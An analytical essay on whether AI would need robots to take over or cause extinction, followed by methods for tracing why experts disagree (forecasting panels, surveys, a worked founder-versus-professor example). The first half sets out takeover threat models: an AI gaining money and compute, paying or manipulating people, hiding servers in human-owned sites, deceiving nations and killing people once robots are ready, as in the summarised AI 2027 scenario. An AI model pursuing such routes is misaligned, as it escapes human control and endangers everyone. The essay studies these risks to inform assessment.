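An AI could cause harm through a single effort, but staying in control would require ongoing work, such as mining copper and replacing electrical transformers. People could do this work for as long as they cooperated. Only an AI that outlived humanity would need machines to do all of it.

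### Acting through computers, money and people

The case that robots are unnecessary has three premises:

1. An AI can get money and computing power over the internet.
2. It can use them to get people to do physical work.
3. It can carry on for long enough before other people stop it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI with internet access "can do anything a remote human worker or hacker could do". They compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers the lack of a body the best counterargument to the idea that AI could take over. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he replies that an AI could seize existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research,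 or "manipulate (or simply pay) large numbers of humans". He also doubts that control requires a physical presence, since people already often act on behalf of others they have never met.

Holden Karnofsky adds an argument based on how many copies of an AI could run at once, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes that an AI able to do any job a person could do remotely would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computers that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year. If each copy needed 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's central figure for a brain, they could run about 30 million, still far more than the number of soldiers in any army.

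But 300 million remote workers can't turn a valve, so the argument depends heavily on getting people to act. The evidence for that is suggestive but limited. Yudkowsky and Soares mention AI models that organised a storytelling event, another that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist, and the users who demanded GPT-4o back after OpenAI withdrew it. None of these people did anything difficult or dangerous, whereas building a secret data centre would take skilled workers months, and some of them would ask who was paying. Ordinary business is better evidence, because a company can already hire builders by email, and the builders rarely need to know what the building is for.

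The premise about time is the weakest. Karnofsky accepts that people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. He answers that human allies could buy or rent property for an "AI headquarters", where AIs could run servers safely. The authorities might not recognise the danger, since the site would officially belong to people. He calls this part of the argument necessarily speculative. His AIs can start without robots, but some of their routes to victory include them, since he suggests they could use such property to set up manufacturing robots that build military equipment.

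Joseph Carlsmith takes a similar middle position in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He treats money, human labour and social influence as routes to power in their own right, but thinks general-purpose robots and flexible automated factories would be especially important because they would give an AI many more options.

Robots matter much less if the aim is only to cause harm. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Michael Vermeer, the RAND researcher who warned about hijacked robots, is more sceptical about extinction, but his team also found engineered pandemics a plausible route to it. The main obstacle, he explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American, is that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could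 eventually revive the species. Causing extinction would therefore require finding the communities that had isolated themselves, which would probably take robots even if starting the epidemic did not.

### Keeping the machines running

AI Impacts, the group that runs the surveys of AI researchers, makes the case for dependence in *A TAI which kills all humans might...* (TAI stands for transformative AI). The argument runs as follows:

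1. AI runs on hardware that people maintain.
2. An AI with long-term goals needs to survive to pursue them.
3. It can't be sure of doing people's work until it has practised.
4. People would probably notice the practice.

It follows that "murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI", unless the AI first makes visible preparations to replace them.

The claim about hardware has the best support. Data centres need electricians, pipefitters, welders and other tradespeople, and CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* lists the shortage of these workers with chips and power as a limit on AI's growth. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that one company dominates the supply of AI chips and another dominates their manufacture. Nobody has properly counted the people who keep today's AI running, but Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems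 can do, guesses that there are tens of millions. Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, agreed with her in a debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*.

However, some of these jobs are more urgent than others. Without staff, much of the electricity grid would probably fail within weeks, but AI Impacts estimates that an AI chip lasts five to seven years. An AI that kept the power on would have years to learn to make chips, and longer if it had stockpiled them. It might also use simpler and slower methods than today's chip factories, which people designed to produce cheaply in bulk. One reader objected that the post overlooks such partial solutions because it never considers that an AI would try to solve the problem. The criticism is fair, but partial solutions would give the AI more time without removing the need for physical work.

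The premise about survival doesn't cover every case either. AI Impacts concedes that an AI might not have long-term goals, and that some human murderers also kill themselves. The argument also holds only if the AI judges its own skills correctly. An AI that wrongly believed it could run the grid might kill as many people as one that was right.

Cotra and Lee disagree most about the importance of knowledge gained through practice. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. He argues that thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error.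 Lee doubts that replacing the staff would make an existing factory much faster, but he accepts that being able to build more factories would be profitable.

Lee also argues that the work is too scattered for a small group of people to cover what robots can't do. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its tasks, somebody has to be in Chile. Suppose AI depends on 50 million jobs. If robots took over 99% of them, AI would still need 500,000 people. To reduce that to 1,000 people, robots would have to take over 99.998%. Cotra thinks such numbers matter for assessing the threat, because an AI that needed only a thousand people might find enough willing defectors or coerce the rest.

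Repairs also limit how much work robots can do. Suppose that each robot breaks down once a week and another robot needs a day to fix it. At any time, a seventh of the robots are broken and a seventh are repairing them, which leaves five-sevenths for other work. If a repair took three and a half days, half would be broken and the other half would be repairing them, leaving none to run a power station. This ignores the work of making spare parts. Lee puts a lot of weight on durability, and seeing a robot sprint or make a peanut butter sandwich provides almost no evidence about it.

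In January 2026 Cotra defined the relevant milestone in a post on Planned Obsolescence. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human being suddenly died. Her forecast and Lee's differ enormously:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | Possible | Not plausible |
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Not plausible |
| Within 20 years | No figure given | Less than 10% |
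| 50% date | Less than 10 years away | 50 years away |
| Never | No figure given | 10% to 20% |

Even if Lee is right, weak robotics would delay extinction much more than takeover. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did key physical tasks. Lee himself expects that an AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues against Vermeer that once people had permanently lost control, an AI would have no reason to hurry and could kill them whenever its robots were ready.

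### Robots built by AI

If the worst outcome has to wait for robots, the next question is how long capable AI would take to get them. The view that it would be quick also has premises that an assessor can test separately:

1. AI becomes very capable while robots are still weak.
2. It can then design better robots and control them well.
3. People help to build them because it pays.
4. Factories can make them in large numbers within a few years.

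*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a transition in which "AIs could design the robots and manage human workers who build them". People would therefore be needed at first, but their work would help remove that need. This also weakens AI Impacts' hope in detection, because people would see the robot factories but probably regard them as good business rather than preparation for an attack.

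The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, shows how this might go. The version in which the United States and China keep racing has roughly this order:

| Date in the scenario | What the AI does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Avoids an open coup because people could still "pull the plug" | Not yet important |
| 2028 | Directs factory workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses | A million a month by the end of the year |
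| 2029 | Arranges a false peace between the two countries | Enough to make people obsolete |
| Mid-2030 | Kills nearly everyone with biological weapons | Drones kill the survivors |

In the scenario, December 2027 is also probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of controlling their future. They lose control through advice, persuasion and office politics, a year before robots arrive in large numbers. The scenario is therefore consistent with Amodei's view that an AI may not need robots to take control, and with AI Impacts' view that an AI would have reason to wait for robots before killing everyone. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* gives physical equipment a larger role in takeover itself, because many routes to takeover involve an AI controlling new infrastructure.

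The production figure in *AI 2027* is hard to reconcile with other forecasts. A million robots a month, or 12 million a year, is above the top of Denain and Rivière's range for humanoid production at the end of 2030, two years after the scenario reaches that rate. If all of them were humanoids, they would need 24 times as many planetary reducers as the world now makes. This isn't a contradiction, because the scenario doesn't say that all the robots are humanoids and it assumes a superintelligent designer, but the date is doubtful if no such designer exists by then.

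Scott Alexander distinguishes two kinds of delay in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. A shortage of computing power could slow AI progress, while construction times and regulations could slow AI's use in the economy. Rapid software progress would overcome the first but not necessarily the second. Lee's favourite example of the second is Starship, whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere.

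Whether better AI would quickly lead to better robots depends on what holds robots back now. Cotra suspects that robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree. Physical Intelligence's teleoperated demonstrations support this view, since the robots' bodies were good enough for many household tasks when people were in control. The demonstrations don't show how well the joints would hold up after a year of work.

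However, the failure of the ordinary vision-language model in Physical Intelligence's tests suggests that a model good at text and pictures can't necessarily control a robot, though a superintelligent AI might do far better. Delay is also a problem. SemiAnalysis' *Where Does a Robot Think?* explains that a data centre can handle a robot's planning, but the robot has to correct its movements hundreds of times a second without waiting for a wireless signal. At 200 corrections a second, a robot would miss ten during a 50-millisecond delay. An AI in a data centre would therefore need good control software on every robot, though it might write that software itself.

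As robots improve, people lose some of their leverage over AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models this mathematically. In its model, an AI's gains from trading with people fall to zero as it stops depending on them. Trade protects people only while the AI's dependence and the losses from a conflict together exceed the share of resources that people need. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI systems that need people to restore them after failures. If these systems depend entirely on people, human survival limits their growth, but sufficiently autonomous systems can keep expanding as humans decline. These models can't predict when AI will become independent, but they give a reason to track how many people it still needs, whatever one thinks of its intentions.

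### What one robot demonstration should change

Suppose that in 2028 a group of robots runs a large data centre for a year. They replace failed servers, repair the cooling pumps and fix one another, and nobody enters the building. This would be a much better test of self-sufficiency than any race, but it should affect the three views very differently:

| View | What would move someone who holds it | Effect of the data centre result |
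|---|---|---|
| AI needs no robots | Very capable AI repeatedly fails to get strangers to complete long physical projects | Almost none |
| Weak robotics delays the danger | The number of people AI depends on falls quickly | Large |
| AI will build its own robots | AI improves greatly but robots don't improve any faster | Depends on who did the engineering |

How much an assessor should change an estimate depends on how much more likely the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose an assessor gives self-sufficient AI by 2036 a 20% chance, and thinks the data centre result is three times as likely if the world is on course for it as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, so the probability rises to about 43%. Any estimate the assessor has of whether an AI could start an epidemic through paid helpers should stay the same, because the robots would be about equally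 likely to succeed whether or not it could.

Working robots should slightly raise the estimated chance that an AI could keep lasting control, because they would weaken the threat of a strike by the people who maintain the servers.

Someone who expects AI to build its own robots would learn more from how the project was done than from its result. If engineers spent five years adapting the building and the machines, the result would hardly change that person's estimate of how fast AI could build robots, but the estimate would change a great deal if an AI system had designed the robots in three months.

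Lee said that a rapid increase in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. By that test, the jump in shipments in the first half of 2026 should make him somewhat less confident. But few of those robots went to factories or warehouses, and he also asked about cost and repairs, on which there is much less evidence.

Cotra and Lee would draw opposite conclusions if specialised machines took over more and more of the work in mines, power stations and chip factories while companies sold few humanoids. Cotra would count that as progress towards self-sufficient AI, because fewer people would be doing the work. Lee would take the lack of humanoids as a sign that the remaining people were hard to replace.

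## Finding out why experts disagree

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee agree that tens of millions of people keep today's AI running, but their dates for AI managing without those people are more than 40 years apart. An assessor who averages the two dates gets one that neither of them believes. It is more useful to find the point where their reasoning separates, which takes five steps:

1. Check that both people mean the same robot, task, date and harm.
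2. Compare their evidence. Each may know of results that the other hasn't seen.
3. Compare their reference classes, the past cases that each uses as a guide.
4. Break the forecast into steps and ask both people for a probability at each one.
5. Ask about values and interests: what each person wants to happen, and what each gains if others believe them.

Motives are the last explanation to consider, because a difference in definitions can easily look like bias. The industry review State of AI predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find a product people wanted. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. The reviewers now say that their scepticism was really about deployment and may still prove right, but that they wrongly assumed investors would soon care about deployment. An expert who was optimistic about investment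 and one who was pessimistic about deployment could both have been right.

The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem with its expert panel. It asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each description of AI progress in 2030, and at first reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. The two are different, because someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is also sure that most of it won't. The institute reworded its report after critics pointed out the difference.

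Once the definitions match, the kind of difference that remains determines what could settle it:

| Kind of difference | Example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Whether a robot with a remote operator counts | Agreeing on the wording |
| Current fact | How often a robot finishes a load of laundry today | Collecting data |
| Forecast | What a humanoid will cost in 2030 | Waiting, and updating as evidence arrives |
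| Cause | Whether more training data makes robots reliable in new homes | Research and critical tests |
| Value | Whether a robot's company is good enough for a lonely person | Negotiation, or putting the issue in other terms |

This classification comes from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), which used language models to break down what guests on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. It paired optimists with pessimists and looked for their root disagreements, leaving out any that would disappear if the pair settled another one. On whether AI threatens human survival, 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. On jobs, 48% were about forecasts and 38% about causes. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, though there were too few of these to be sure.

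The share of disagreements attributed to values could be too low, because speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated and the language models had to infer them. Two human reviewers were satisfied with 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but this check did not cover how the models sorted the disagreements. Podcast guests are also an unusual sample of experts. Even so, Koçak and colleagues give an assessor a good reason to ask whether experts disagree about mechanisms before assuming they disagree about values.

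### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

Two experts can seem further apart than they are if each gives a single date and no range. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked a panel of 339 experts for ranges too, which let them split the total variation in two:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central forecasts

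Suppose one expert expects a milestone in 2032 and another in 2040, each with a standard deviation of 4 years. Each expert's own variance is 4² = 16. Each date is 4 years from their average, so the variance between them is also 16. The total variance is 32, half from the experts' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them.

The panel's real forecasts showed almost the same split, with 49% of the variance within experts and 51% between them. An assessor who consults one expert and treats that person's range as the whole uncertainty will miss about half of the variance. In the example, the range would be about 30% too narrow, because its standard deviation would be 4 years instead of 5.7. The panel's split is an average over many questions about AI, so it may be quite different for a particular question about robots.

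### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about AI can reach agreement through debate. It recruited 11 people who were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts, held video calls and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

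| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median risk by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI replaces people as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

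The gap shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group changed its views, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

The lower rows show where the groups disagreed much better than the headline figures do. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work this century. They differed on how long it would then take AI to become far more capable than people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Some sceptics added that an AI would need strong physical capabilities to do severe harm, which makes robotics part of the dispute. The groups also started from different reference classes: the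 sceptics used the world's usually slow pace of change, while the concerned group used the large mammals that died out on most continents after people arrived.

A question is useless as a crux if its answer wouldn't change a person's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's notes give the example of an imaginary forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% whether or not a deadly cyberattack happens first. Even the best cruxes were weak. The institute expected one of its top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the concerned group and the sceptics when the answer arrives in 2030. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The concerned group's best questions tended to be about alignment research, and the sceptics' about lethal technology and AI systems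 seeking power. Near-term economic effects, which people argue about constantly, would have moved neither group much.

The results probably make experts look more stubborn than they are. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, and found the concerned group through the effective altruism movement and staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. The outcome in question was also up to 77 years away, so little that happened in eight weeks could give either side strong evidence. Views can change faster when events provide evidence. When the institute asked a question about AI's impact on society again nine months later, experts and superforecasters both expected more impact than before, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

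Conditional questions can also show where experts disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. If two experts accepted these figures, but one gave rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 80%, their overall estimates would be 2.8% and 8.4%, ignoring intermediate rates of progress. Their estimates would differ threefold only because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, even though they agree about the risk at each rate of progress.

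### What surveys of researchers reveal about values

A person can think autonomous weapons would work well and still reject them, so a survey about weapons has to separate moral objections from other doubts. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed people who publish on machine learning about whether they supported colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons for their country's military, surveillance technology for its intelligence agencies, and logistics software for its military. Each person was asked about two of the three. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on the weapons but objected less to the logistics software, so hostility to the military can't fully explain their opposition to the weapons.

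The survey defined the weapons as systems that can target and fire on their own once a person has activated them. This definition excludes Ukraine's target lock, where a person picks the target, so a researcher could oppose the weapons in the survey and still support most of the drones now in use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) similarly measures, in nine countries, whether the public finds lethal autonomy morally unacceptable separately from what it thinks of military AI. Better data on hit rates is unlikely to persuade someone who objects in principle.

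On catastrophic risk, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. In one, AI is a tool that people can control, and in the other, an agent that they may not be able to. These are average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
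|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The groups therefore differ about technical matters as well as about how worried to be. Overall, 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, though they can seem contradictory when reported briefly, and at least a fifth must have held both.

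The figures for safety researchers are fragile. All nine of Field's averages for them are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship Field also belonged to, and only 10% of the people he emailed took part.

### Training and inside knowledge

Field found that the least worried experts also knew the least about ideas from AI safety, and concluded that better explanations might help. But being worried could equally lead people to read about safety. The adversarial collaboration can't separate training from opinion either, because all nine superforecasters were in the sceptical group.

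Better evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these groups, and few that were statistically significant. Training may have more influence on which aspect of a question people notice. In *We ask the experts*, an older set of University of Cambridge interviews, three researchers answered the same questions about robots, including whether advances in AI should scare us. On that question, the cosmologist Martin Rees discussed computer networks with goals of their own, the bioengineer Daniel Wolpert compared the benefits of robots with their misuse, and the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson asked why people are afraid. But despite their different training, Rees and Wolpert both observed that robots were clumsier than a child.

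Access to unpublished results matters in some cases. Benjie Holson shortened his forecast for home robots after Physical Intelligence published its results. People inside the company had the same evidence earlier, so until then they had good reason to be more optimistic than he was. Developers also see failures that don't appear in videos, which should make them more cautious. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The small gap between industry staff and everyone else on the panel suggests that inside knowledge doesn't produce a large, lasting difference, although the panel's industry members mostly work on AI in general rather than on robots.

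### Financial interest

Elon Musk has said that Tesla could be making a million Optimus robots a year by 2030. Cone and McLoughlin (2025), in *Are humanoid robots creepy?*, note that he reportedly won't receive his full pay deal until Tesla has sold a million humanoids. This incentive is a good reason to discount his forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong or that he doesn't believe it.

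Money does not fully explain why experts disagree. Robot builders have a financial reason to be optimistic, but Jacobs reports in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* that many at the 2025 Humanoids Summit in California were not. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, called full two-legged humanoids "the Newtons of our times", after Apple's unsuccessful handheld computer of the 1990s. Nicolaus Radford, the head of Persona AI, urged the industry to be realistic about how soon customers would adopt humanoids and said that helping in homes was far beyond current robots.

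Robot builders' caution deserves extra weight only if it goes against their commercial interest, and here it often doesn't. Weave makes robots that fold laundry in laundromats, and Persona is developing a welding robot for a shipbuilder. Jeff Mahler, who also doubted a near-term revolution, works for Ambi Robotics, which sells package sorters. All three companies benefit if customers stop waiting for a general-purpose robot. Musk's warning that the rollout of Optimus will be "agonizingly slow" (Fortune, 2026) is more informative because it goes against his interest.

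People who warn about AI have interests too. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right, they are some of the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. The leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI much sooner than the expert panel does, but they have more money at stake and more inside knowledge, so the comparison can't show which of these explains the difference.

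### Demonstrations, fiction and the human shape

Karol Hausman, who co-founded a robotics company, admits that he, like other people, is bad at judging progress in robotics. This suggests that expertise doesn't fully protect against misjudging what is impressive. Brooks complains that people hear about a new research result and think it will change everything. Ani Kelkar of the consultancy McKinsey told the Wall Street Journal that people were extrapolating from videos of robots doing laundry to a butler who can do everything.

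Still, ignoring demonstrations would be a mistake. Holson was right to respond to Physical Intelligence's results, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory had. But a backflip, for example, is mainly evidence about a robot's motors, so an assessor should ask which estimate a demonstration ought to change.

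Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at MIT, argues in Freethink's *Meet MIT's Kate Darling* that people instinctively compare robots to themselves, especially when the robots have a human shape. She says this comparison feeds a "misplaced" fear that robots will rise up or replace us one for one. She prefers to compare robots to animals, which changed farming and transport because their skills differ from ours. Richardson similarly thinks the fear of robots has more to do with people's fear of each other than with the machines.

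Some evidence supports the psychological part of this. Darling showed a robotic baby seal to colleagues who design such machines, and they cooed over it like anyone else. But a robot doesn't need a human shape to get this kind of reaction, since people also name their Roombas and feel sorry for them when they get stuck.

The evidence that fiction makes people overestimate the danger is weaker. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the general public gave a 35% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62% and superforecasters 70%. If films were raising these estimates, the public's would probably have been the highest. The survey asked about AI in general, so films could still distort what people expect of humanoids.

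Even fully explaining where a fear comes from would not show that it is unfounded. Darling's claim that the fear of a robot uprising is misplaced depends on a separate premise, that we are nowhere near superintelligence, which many experts now dispute. Her comparison of robots to animals also breaks down on security, because an attacker could hijack thousands of robots with one software update but could not do the same to animals. She is probably right that watching for a robot uprising distracts people from more ordinary harms, such as those from armed drones, which look nothing like people but have done most of the killing by robots so far.

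### A founder and an academic on home humanoids

Suppose the founder of a humanoid company says people will have humanoids at home by 2030, and a robotics professor says they won't. The founder, the professor and their probabilities are invented, but real people hold similar views. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the technology for humanoids is "just around the corner". Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin told AIhub (2026) that humanoids are rarely the right solution for an application today.

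Biswas and the founder agree on more than their slogans suggest. Biswas also describes a sharp rise in what humanoids can do, with better hardware, better algorithms and controllers that learn to walk in simulation. The founder accepts Epoch AI's finding that robots already navigate in commercial use but are not yet deployed for most household tasks. Both know that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about half the time on Holson's tasks.

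The slogan itself could mean several things, and the published forecasts differ accordingly:

| Possible meaning | Forecast |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose robot that learns tasks from video is on sale for under $20,000 before 2030 | 74% |
| Companies sell humanoids for household tasks before 2031 | 3.47 million sold |
| A million humanoids work worldwide, in any job | About 2035 |
| Household humanoids arrive | 2040s |

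The first forecast, as of July 2026, is from Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*. The question doesn't require the robot to be a humanoid or to do chores well. The second is from Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), where only 23 people had made a forecast by October 2025. The third is an estimate by FEV Consulting, which advises robot makers, and the fourth is Fortune's summary of a Bank of America forecast.

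Some of these differences are real. If companies sell 3.47 million household humanoids by the end of 2030, a forecast of a million working humanoids in 2035 is far too low, unless most of the robots go unused. If shipments double every year from 50,000 in 2026, companies will ship only 1.55 million humanoids of all kinds by the end of 2030.

The founder and the professor settle on a milestone of 100,000 households each using a humanoid every week for ordinary chores, with no remote operator, by the end of 2030. When they compare evidence, the founder cites falling prices, and the professor cites Kelkar's estimate that only about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying robots goes to the machine and the rest to safety systems. At that ratio, a $20,000 robot would cost $100,000 to deploy. But Kelkar's figure is for heavy, fast machines, and a light humanoid might avoid some of the expense.

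The founder and the professor also use different reference classes. The founder thinks of the cheap Chinese robot dogs that undercut Boston Dynamics, while the professor thinks of Waymo's fifteen years of development. Brooks would add that technologies that reshaped the economy needed over 50 years of large-scale use, but putting robots in 100,000 households is a much smaller change. Both the founder and the professor can use Dogrusoz's comparison with Apple's Newton. The founder can argue that the idea was right, since smartphones later did the same job, and the professor can answer that the wait was about a decade, which would put the successful home humanoid around 2035.

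Giving probabilities for each step prevents them from arguing about different obstacles. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, forecasters discussing the same manual jobs stress quite different things: one the poor dexterity of today's humanoids, another the sheer number of robots needed to replace seven million jobs, and a third the companies' determination to automate the work. The founder and the professor give these figures:

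| Step, by the end of 2030 | Founder | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| A humanoid finishes 95% of attempts at ten common chores in homes it hasn't trained in | 70% | 15% |
| If so, companies make 100,000 and sell them for under $20,000 | 80% | 70% |
| If so, 100,000 households buy one and use it every week | 80% | 60% |
| All three | 45% | 6% |

The first step accounts for most of the gap. If the professor accepted the founder's 70% for that step and changed nothing else, the professor's total would rise from 6% to 29%. Accepting the founder's figures for the other two steps instead would raise it only to about 10%. So the two can stop arguing about prices and concentrate on reliability in unfamiliar homes.

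They can then look for an early test. Suppose that an independent laboratory offers to run the ten chores in 20 unfamiliar homes before the end of 2027. The founder gives a 40% chance that some humanoid will pass, and the professor 5%. A person's current forecast P should equal the average of the two forecasts they would hold afterwards:

P = q P₁ + (1 − q) P₀

Here q is the chance of a pass, P₁ the forecast after a pass and P₀ the forecast if no robot passes. These figures satisfy the formula for both of them:

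| | Founder | Professor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 45% | 6% | 39 points |
| If a humanoid passes | 66% | 44% | 22 points |
| If none passes | 31% | 4% | 27 points |

Either result would close at least 30% of the gap, far more than the 5% in the adversarial collaboration. The numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect better cruxes here, because the test measures the disputed step directly and comes three years before the outcome instead of seventy.

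The remaining disagreement is partly about values. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol told AIhub that we need robots built for particular tasks, and that several of them working together might match a person's abilities. A professor who shares her view may think home humanoids are a poor use of money even if they would sell, and no test result in 2027 would settle that disagreement.

They may also not need to agree before acting. To break even, an investor needs success to return about 2.2 times the stake if the chance of success is 45%, or about 17 times if it is 6%. An investor who expects a successful home humanoid to return 50 times the stake could accept the professor's forecast and still fund the founder.
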